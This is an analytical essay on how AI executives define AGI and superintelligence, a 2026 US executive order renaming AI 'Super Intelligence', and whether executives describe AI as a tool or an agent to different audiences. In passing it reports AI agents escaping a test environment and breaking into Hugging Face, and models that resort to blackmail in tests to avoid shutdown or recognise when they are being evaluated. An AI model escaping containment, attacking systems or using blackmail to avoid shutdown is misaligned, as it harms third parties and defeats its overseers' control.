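Other executives and investors became more reserved about AGI during 2025. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called AGI "overhyped". Goldman thought one of the biggest causes of the shift was GPT-5, which came out in August and struck many people as a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who gained readers from the disappointment, wrote in AI as Normal Technology that it was strange to change one's mind about the future of AI because of one product.

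Altman was already playing AGI down at Davos 19 months before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 can't be why he started. Beebom reports another explanation, that he wanted an easier way out of OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. AGI would have been easier to declare if the term meant something modest. But he was still calling the term poorly defined in August 2026, four months after the companies dropped the AGI clause.

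Executives did not stay this reserved about AGI. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* that he expected "profound changes" to people and society, with AI improving much faster than most people think (Clark, 2026). By September, Huang was announcing that AGI had arrived, though he had just called AGI milestones "senseless".

These events fit the smooth-curve reading best. Experts who looked at the same model in September 2026 disagreed about whether it was AGI, and the announcements did not change any contract or law.

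Adoption has also been slow so far. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and pay were still rising, though their jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still can't work without supervision and can't do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. This evidence can't show which camp is right about what comes next, because people who expect superintelligence soon had predicted much the same. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who come from both camps, agreed that AI would work mainly as an ordinary tool until "strong AGI" arrived, and would keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029.

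The reading that danger will come later held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes this as the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack. But Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the models had not really gone rogue and that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

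Either way, the danger came from systems that Altman did not yet count as AGI, since he was still predicting AGI for the end of the year. The breach also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can choose how much power an AI has, because nobody chose to give these models access to Hugging Face. They could reply that OpenAI built a bad container and should build a better one.

Altman's DealBook remark is still partly right, because he said "a lot of" the safety concerns, not all of them, and a break-in at one company is far less serious than the extinction he has warned about. But a safety duty that began only at AGI would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity could have covered them, because it depends on what a model can do, not what it is called.

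## Why did the goal become "powerful AI" and "superintelligence"?

While Altman was telling audiences that AGI would matter less than they thought, he and his rivals were choosing other words for what they wanted to build. Amodei replaced the term with "powerful AI" in October 2024. Over the next year or so, Zuckerberg, Suleyman and an Amazon research lab each added a new adjective to an older phrase, and at the end of 2025 Altman proposed a definition of superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump told US agencies to use "superintelligence" for all AI, including very simple programs.

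### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei introduced his term in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do. He disliked "AGI" because he found it imprecise and thought it had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He gave his replacement a list of properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
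- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including a mouse, a keyboard, video and the internet, and does so better than the most capable people.
- It can work on a task for hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
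- The copies can work separately or together.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some arithmetic shows how large the country would be. If $N$ copies work at $v$ times human speed for all 168 hours of the week, and a person works 40, the copies do the work of

$$W = N \times v \times \frac{168}{40}$$

full-time people. A million copies at ten times human speed come to 42 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million.

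He didn't expect science to speed up nearly that much, because cells take time to grow and drug trials need patients. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

Amodei's definition sets a lower standard for quality of thinking than Bostrom's 1998 definition, since "most relevant fields" leaves room for weaknesses and Amodei doesn't list wisdom. But it adds requirements for speed and the number of minds, which Bostrom's definition did not mention. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms, which surpass people through speed, the number of minds working together, or the quality of their thinking. Amodei's country of geniuses gets most of its power from speed and numbers.

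The name "powerful AI" is looser than "AGI", because any strong product is powerful, but Amodei's list of what it means is much tighter. It sets the human standard at the best people, defines autonomy as weeks of unsupervised work, and excludes physical labour, all points that OpenAI's Charter left open. In March 2025 Anthropic also gave the White House a date, late 2026 or early 2027, which is a forecast that can turn out wrong. However, Amodei did not say what test would show that a system qualifies or who would judge it, and people who hear only the name get none of the detail.

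### Personal, humanist and useful

In June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and on 30 July he published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He imagined everyone having an assistant that knows them well and helps them reach their goals, make things and be a better friend. It would work through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. By contrast, he wrote, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a "dole".

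The letter does not define superintelligence, but on Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg told investors that the company meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. That definition is at least as strict as Bostrom's. The assistant described in the letter could be far weaker, since software can remind someone of a friend's birthday without surpassing human intelligence. "Personal" describes who will control the system and benefit from it, not how capable it must be. Zuckerberg mentioned "novel safety concerns" but did not explain how a system better than its owner in every way would remain an assistant.

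Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* appeared on 6 November 2025, nine days after a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. He described very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits, and focuses on particular problems. He ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", which is close to what many researchers fear superintelligence would be.

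Medicine was one of his main examples. Earlier that year, Microsoft had tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Paired with OpenAI's o3 model, the system got 85.5 per cent right. Practising doctors who tried some of the cases averaged 20 per cent, though Microsoft did not let them look anything up or consult colleagues, as they would in a hospital. Microsoft called the work a path to "medical superintelligence". That phrase contradicts itself if "superintelligence" is used in Bostrom's sense, because a system that surpasses people only in medicine is as narrow as a chess computer.

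Suleyman's goal may well be safer than a general superintelligence, and he openly said it was narrower, but he still called it superintelligence. Its limits are also unspecified, so an outsider couldn't tell when Microsoft had exceeded them.

Amazon's phrase, "useful general intelligence", comes from a San Francisco lab the company opened in December 2024 under David Luan, a former OpenAI researcher. Luan has described AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they want on a computer. The lab's first product, Nova Act, lets developers build agents that operate a web browser. Amazon advertised that Nova Act scored above 90 per cent on internal tests of tasks such as picking dates and using drop-down menus.

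This is the most modest goal of the group and far from Bostrom's. "Help" implies that a person stays in charge, and the description doesn't require the machine to outperform anyone. The goal is also fairly easy to check, because a tester can list computer tasks and count how many the model completes, although Amazon would still have to set a pass mark.

### Altman's superintelligence

OpenAI had used "superintelligence" for a later stage than AGI since at least May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about how to govern systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In his January 2025 post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", but he didn't explain what that sense was.

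He defined superintelligence that December on the Big Technology Podcast, where he also suggested that AGI had gone "whooshing by". By his definition, a superintelligence would do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company, or head of a very large scientific lab.

The last condition makes the definition unusual. Let $q(H)$ be how well the best person does a job alone, $q(M)$ how well the machine does it alone, and $q(H+M)$ how well the person does it with the machine's help. Most definitions of AGI compare $q(M)$ with $q(H)$. Altman requires

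$$q(M) > q(H+M).$$

A person who accepted all of the machine's advice would do as well as the machine. The machine alone can therefore beat a person using it only if people, on balance, make things worse when they overrule it. Altman took the idea from chess. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, until the programs became so good that the human partner made the pair weaker.

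This definition is more precise than any Altman has offered for AGI. His three jobs also correspond roughly to the social skill, general wisdom and scientific creativity in Bostrom's definition. Altman's definition would be hard to apply, because nobody can score a president the way they score a chess player, and part of a president's job is to answer to voters. It also has an awkward consequence for safety, because if human supervisors make a system worse at its job, its owner has a commercial reason to remove them just when people would most want them to stay.

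### Three machines

Three imaginary machines show how far apart these goals are. The first diagnoses disease better than every doctor but does nothing else. The second does any computer task about as well as an average employee. The third outperforms the best people in nearly every field, works for weeks without supervision, and runs in millions of fast copies.

| Goal | Diagnosis only | Average office worker | Better in practically every field |
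|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Amodei's powerful AI | No | No | Yes |
| Zuckerberg's superintelligence, as defined for investors | No | No | Only if it has no weak spots |
| Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence, as described in his letter | No | Probably | Only if it serves individual users |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Yes | Unclear | Not if it is unbounded |
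| Amazon's useful general intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altman's superintelligence | No | No | Probably |
| "Super Intelligence" under Trump's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amodei, Altman and Amazon's lab set goals more precise than "AGI", though the goals differ widely in ambition. Adding "personal" or "humanist" to "superintelligence" loosens the term, because it relaxes the requirement that the system surpass people in general. Each word also adds a promise about whom the system serves. The US government's version includes everything.

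### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, a few hours after hosting technology executives for lunch at the White House. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can stay as they are. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old words where the order applies.

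The order gives Super Intelligence the same legal definition that artificial intelligence already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and programs that suggest films fit this description, so they count as Super Intelligence under the order.

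According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. The firm sees more potential in another provision, which gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. He has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence.

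The 60 days ended on 28 November. There seem to have been no news reports by early December that Kratsios had delivered a proposal, but he may have delivered one privately, since the order does not require anyone to publish it. Only Congress could write a new definition into law.

Under the order, Kratsios has to draft a definition that reflects the abilities Trump praised in its opening section, where he wrote that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". If Kratsios keeps the broad wording, the definition will still cover spam filters, which only automate one task. If he limits the definition to the most advanced systems and Congress replaces the old one with the new one, laws that now cover ordinary AI could stop covering it. He could avoid both problems by defining Super Intelligence as a special kind of AI, but the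 government would then have to bring back the old term for everything else.

### The accord signed the same day

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. Amodei had stopped using "AGI" because of the hype around it, but he signed a document with "Super Intelligence" in its title.

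The title does little work, because the passages that Republic World quotes attach the duties to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep them from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
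4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. The accord gives a better answer than most executives' remarks about AGI to the question of who checks, but it sets no level at which a company must stop.

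TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that after a later meeting with White House officials, the signatories promised to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and publish a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to agree on minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time without agreeing on what superintelligence means. Arnold & Porter adds that regulators could pursue a signatory that broke its promises, for instance by treating them as deceptive statements to the public or to investors.

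### Musk's company, the SEC and the earnings calls

Musk adopted the new label most visibly. His AI company changed its name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, also supported the change, and the Pentagon renamed its AI office.

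Trump then turned to businesses and the press. In October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", and on 28 November he complained about a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial". He added, of the new term, that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would "soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes both posts.

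The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes how the SEC might mandate the term. It could issue guidance, question companies whose filings use the old word, or make a formal rule, which would probably need a cost-benefit analysis. Any of these could lead to a lawsuit over the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate speech. As a precedent, 72news.ru mentions a 2015 appeals court decision against an SEC requirement that companies use particular wording. The rule made manufacturers report whether their products had been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

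A mandatory label would also work against the SEC's main purpose. Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to forecast how much milk to order. If its annual report says that superintelligence runs its supply chain, an investor who knows the ordinary meaning of the word will badly overestimate the company. The SEC can tell companies to avoid terms that might confuse investors, but the label would require them to use one.

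The earnings season after the order was an early sign of how listed companies would respond, but reports conflict on whether Microsoft adopted the label. Both versions could be true, because a company can write "AI" in an earnings release checked by its lawyers while its executives say "superintelligence" on the call with analysts. Microsoft's usage is especially hard to interpret because Suleyman has run a team with "superintelligence" in its name since November 2025. An executive who used the word might have meant that team's research, the government's new name for AI, or superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Counting mentions on calls would therefore be a poor way to tell who has accepted the new name. In late November The Straits Times still found it unclear how far technology leaders would go in adopting it, although Musk had corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

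### The case for the name and the case against it

The White House has given several reasons for ordering US agencies to call AI "super intelligence." In September, Trump argued at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). According to an official fact sheet, the old name also implied that the tools merely copy human thinking. In the order, Trump wrote that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use.

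The complaint about "artificial" has some merit. The word can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers, and a newcomer can't tell which meaning applies in the phrase. The claim about history is weaker. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, where he and his co-authors hoped to find out how machines could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves.

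Calling AI "machine intelligence" would have removed the word "artificial" without making a claim about how clever the machines are. Before signing the order, Trump asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

Hindustan Times gives a more political reason, that Trump wanted to improve public opinion of AI at a time of anger over jobs and electricity prices. A Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71 per cent of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The two kinds of reason are compatible, and a White House spokesperson came close to combining them when she told reporters the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

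*Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) raises the main objection, which is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Many researchers fear that people could not control a superintelligence in the older sense, and they need a name for it that doesn't cover current products.

The loss affects existing documents. In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If "superintelligence" has the government's meaning, the ban would cover spam filters. A senator who supported the statement would first have to explain that she did not mean the kind of AI her own office uses.

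The meaning of Altman's 30 November call for limits on superintelligence also depends on the definition. Under Bostrom's definition, superintelligence is far smarter than people, so a limit on it would come very late. Under the government's definition, Altman was asking for limits on the AI that companies are building now. His essay with Brockman fits the government's definition better, but a rival or a regulator could reasonably take it either way.

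The damage depends on how many people adopt the new usage, and so far few have. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a Washington Post analysis that found the new name in only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians since the order. At a series of Federal Reserve panels, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times.

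Government forms may spread the term "superintelligence" further. The Census Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that it was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". In the survey that ran from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9 per cent of firms answered that they did not know, up from 9.6 per cent in the previous survey. The share answering no fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent, and the share answering yes barely changed. The new name may have made some firms that know they have no AI hesitate to answer no, but the published files don't show when the wording changed, so the cause could be something else.

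## Do executives call AI a tool to one audience and a transformation to another?

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI might do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted governments to plan for "the possibility of existential risk". The contrast could suggest that executives change their story to suit the listener.

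A tool does nothing until a person uses it, and that person is responsible for the result. An agent acts on its own and might transform society by taking over people's work or escaping their control.

### What each description implies

A carpenter who drops a hammer on someone's foot is responsible for the injury, and the hammer's maker is responsible only if the hammer was defective. If AI is a tool, a customer who relies on its bad advice is in the carpenter's position. If AI acts by itself, a court has to find another responsible party, because nobody can sue software. That could be the company that runs the agent, since employers already answer for their employees' mistakes at work, or the company that built it.

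How people describe AI also affects what they want to regulate. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called AI "just a tool" at a Senate hearing and concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses of it, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Someone who expects AI to escape control would want rules that apply before anyone uses a model. Altman suggested something like this at the same hearing, with licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability.

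An AI company has a reason to describe the same product as a tool to a judge and as a worker to a buyer. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks at \$60,000 a year and spends \$500 a year on software for each of them. A company selling a tool for the clerks competes for a software budget of \$50,000, while one selling a replacement for them competes for a payroll of \$6 million, which is 120 times as much.

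### Six days in May 2023

Altman's "tool" remark came in answer to a question about his fears. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, saying GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs" and, a moment later, that it would "entirely automate away some jobs". Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but he didn't mention extinction.

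The "tool" remark and the essay of 22 May are consistent because they concern different systems. The essay compared the risks of 2023's systems to those of other internet technologies and used alarming language only about superintelligence.

Altman had also given the senators a somewhat more alarming picture of AI. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reports that he agreed powerful new models should get as much regulatory scrutiny as nuclear reactors. He also used the "tool" framing with reporters that day. *Anti-'Terminator': AI not a 'creature' working toward self-awareness, OpenAI CEO Altman says* (Colton and Murray, 2023) reports that when they asked how soon AI might become self-aware, he told them not to "anthropomorphize" it.

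Altman's silence about extinction is harder to explain by the distinction between present and future systems, because Blumenthal had asked about the long term. Altman may just have followed the senator's lead on jobs, and everyone in the room had just heard Blumenthal read out Altman's line. But Altman had written that line eight years earlier, so he can't have discovered the danger in the six days after the hearing. On 30 May he signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, and in July OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction".

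OpenAI was also becoming more open about the subject with everyone. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's official blog had used the word "superintelligence" on only two occasions since 2015, both in 2023.

The two statements conflict more seriously over audits. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should test models and publish scorecards. Altman called this "a great idea" and said independent audits were very important. In the essay, he and his co-authors wanted companies to be able to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and they described existing models as far below the level that worried them. A senator could have concluded that OpenAI wanted outside audits of models like GPT-4, though the essay shows that it opposed compulsory ones. Altman may have had voluntary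 checks of accuracy in mind at the hearing, but he didn't say so.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Altman used both framings in a single speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He described AI as a transformation when he said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He described it as a tool when he said that the best version of AI would give people "more agency" and that AI "should be built for people", as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) reports. The two descriptions are compatible because the first is of a danger and the second is of an aim.

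Amodei told the same meeting that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he asked for "common global standards" for testing whether people might lose control of a model. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Amodei signed Trump's voluntary accord at the White House six days after his own speech.

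Someone who wants a global standard can still sign a national one, so it would be unfair to call this a contradiction. A signature on a collective text is also weak evidence of how the signer would describe AI in his own words. In OpenAI's case the evidence is even weaker, because Altman gave the speech but Brockman signed the accord.

Amodei has described AI to other audiences in much the same way. In a November 2025 television interview, he agreed that AI was "an experiment" and expected it to become "smarter than most or all humans in most or all ways" (CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*). In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly" because AI systems were becoming more powerful. The phrase "more publicly" suggests that he had already told some people privately.

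Altman used X to call for limits on superintelligence a day before he told Amazon's customers how smart OpenAI's next models would be. Both remarks describe a transformation, but he emphasised the danger when addressing the public and the product's power when addressing potential customers.

### Huang, Suleyman and Nadella

Huang told an Nvidia conference in Washington in October 2025 that "AI is not a tool." He argued that, unlike programs such as Excel, AI does work and uses tools itself, and concluded that the industry could now sell to the part of the economy that pays for labour. Five months earlier, at the Milken Institute's conference in California, he had said that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI rather than to AI itself. That remark makes AI sound like a tool, but it is compatible with his later one because managers also use workers. Both conferences attracted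 people from business and finance, so the difference in audience explains little.

In a TED talk in April 2024, Suleyman suggested thinking of AI as a new "digital species". In August 2025 he published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people and not build it to be a person. By then he was worried about users who believed that chatbots were conscious. He could have changed his mind in those sixteen months, and he had offered "species" as a metaphor.

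Nadella, Suleyman's boss, told Bloomberg a few weeks after the TED talk that he disliked anthropomorphising AI and thought of it as a tool. In December 2025 he wrote that AI should support human potential and not replace it. He has been consistent on this point, and his test for AGI, a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, doesn't contradict it, because a tool can transform an economy, as the steam engine did. Calling AI a tool does conflict with claiming that it acts by itself or might escape control, but Nadella claimed neither in these remarks.

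### What companies tell investors

Companies choose their words more carefully when someone can sue over them. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus may have to compensate investors even if the omission was an honest mistake, which encourages long lists of risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

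Anthropic's list of risk factors was still unusually long. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft that Anthropic had prepared by late September. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in its main body, or 31 per cent, compared with 38 of 277, or 14 per cent, in SpaceX's prospectus. The risk section had grown to 93 pages by the time Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October.

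The content was also unusual. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Large technology companies have tended to warn investors about AI as they would about any product that might fail. Microsoft has warned for years that its algorithms may be flawed and its data biased, Alphabet mentions ethical and legal challenges, and Meta warns that its AI work may not succeed. Wang and Soni doubted that more than a few companies, if any, had ever warned that their product could lead to human extinction.

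Anthropic also warned that it is less able to judge whether its models are safe when they recognise that they are being tested. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company listed as a business risk that its models might develop "forms of sentience or moral status". That would make them more than tools.

Anthropic told investors and diplomats roughly the same thing about AI's dangers in the same weeks. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound like as normal a company as possible. He has a point about the passive voice, since Amodei said at the UN "I even believe" that AI could endanger humanity, whereas the filing attributed such concerns to people inside and outside the company.

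Anthropic also told investors that future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid being shut down. It was not claiming that Claude currently behaves this way, IBTimes UK reports. But Claude models had already resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's own tests, CBS News reported in 2025. Whether a risk has already occurred can matter in law. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Alphabet had presented a security problem as hypothetical after it had occurred. Anthropic could answer that it published the test results itself, and that blackmail in a staged test is different from blackmail in ordinary use.

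What Amodei told the UN about pace is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told investors. He promised the Security Council that the company "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each release is safe. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic also warned in the public filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic would not face that risk if it always slowed down enough.

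A prospectus lists what might go wrong despite the company's intentions, so the warning doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. But thezvi read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself and, apart from admitting outside evaluators, wanted the whole industry to act together. Amodei left out that condition when he made his promise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that the race was "the product of choices" made by the companies.

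Despite the warnings, investors put \$81 billion into Anthropic when it listed in November, the largest listing in history, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

By early December, OpenAI had no public prospectus to compare with Altman's speeches. It filed confidentially in June (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and has not set a date for its listing. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI gave investors a document in March that listed its dependence on Microsoft, a possible shortage of chips, and lawsuits over suicides that ChatGPT had allegedly triggered. The article doesn't mention a loss of control, but it was mainly about Microsoft and may have left out other risks in the document.

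### Contracts and courts

Companies treat AI most firmly as a tool in their contracts with customers. An older version of Anthropic's customer terms makes customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their intended use and whether a person should review it first. Altman similarly said in the Senate that users needed to be "responsible for verifying what the models say".

Anthropic told investors that this arrangement might not hold up. According to IBTimes UK, it warned that customers could sue over harm done by agents they had configured and supervised themselves. The law on decisions that no human made is still unsettled, and the limits in Anthropic's terms might not prove "enforceable or adequate". The prospectus is consistent with the contract, since it assesses whether a court would agree with how the contract assigns responsibility.

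OpenAI relied on the "tool" framing in a case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its November 2025 reply, the company denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, argued in a lawsuit over another teenager's death that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage and let most of the case proceed.

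A defendant can also benefit from describing a chatbot as an agent. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. In its February 2024 decision, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Lawyers use whatever defence is available, so these cases are poor evidence of what executives believe, but better evidence that companies can use either framing to try to avoid responsibility.

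### Which pairs conflict?

Executives can defend many of these contrasts by saying that present systems are tools and future ones may not be. The table shows where that defence works. "Not needed" means the two statements are consistent without it.

| Speaker and dates | To one audience | To another | Verdict | Does the present–future defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 16 and 22 May 2023 | Senate: GPT-4 is a tool | Blog readers: superintelligence may bring existential risk | Consistent | Yes |
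| Altman, 16 and 22 May 2023 | Senate: independent audits are very important | Blog readers: audits are "burdensome" for weaker models | Contradictory, unless he meant voluntary audits | No, both concern present models |
| Altman, 30 November and 1 December 2026 | X: superintelligence needs limits | Amazon's customers: the next models will be the smartest thing known | Different emphasis | Not needed |
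| Amodei, 23 and 29 September 2026 | UN: the world needs common standards | White House: signs a voluntary national accord | Different emphasis | No |
| Amodei and Anthropic, September 2026 | UN: AI could endanger humanity | Investors: AI could pose existential risks | Consistent | Not needed |
| Amodei and Anthropic, September 2026 | UN: Anthropic will slow down as much as necessary | Investors: constant releases are inherent to staying at the frontier | Contradictory if safety takes longer than competition allows | No |
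| Huang, May and October 2025 | Milken: people who use AI will take jobs | Nvidia conference: AI is not a tool | Different emphasis | No |
| Suleyman, April 2024 and August 2025 | TED: AI is like a digital species | Essay readers: AI should be for people | Different emphasis, perhaps a change of mind | No |
| Nadella, May 2024 and December 2025 | Bloomberg: AI is a tool | Blog readers: AI should support people | Consistent | Not needed |

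The defence has become weaker since 2023. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, so calling it a tool was reasonable. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council two months later, "We were attacked by AI." Executives who call such systems tools now have to explain how that word fits actions no user ordered.

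The table is also open to the charge of cherry-picking. If an executive makes $n$ public remarks in a year, a critic can form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs from them. A hundred remarks give 4,950 pairs. If only one pair in 500 sounds contradictory by accident, through a slip or a missing qualification, the critic will still find about ten. Journalists add to the problem by quoting the most striking lines. Legit.ng's report of Altman's UN speech leads with AI that expands what people can do, while Mint's quotes his fear of losing control of the future. Someone who set one article beside the other could conclude that he had told two audiences different things, although he was speaking to the same fifteen-member council.

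In a fairer test, researchers would choose which weeks to study before looking at what the executives had said in them, then collect every statement from those weeks and remove any sign of the audience. Someone else would sort the statements by whether they describe AI as a tool, an agent or neither. If the tool descriptions still clustered in legislatures and the agent descriptions at sales events, that would support the charge. No such study of these executives seems to exist, and famous pairs of statements like those in the table can't show how often any of them changes framing with the audience.

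## What does "safe and beneficial" commit a company to?

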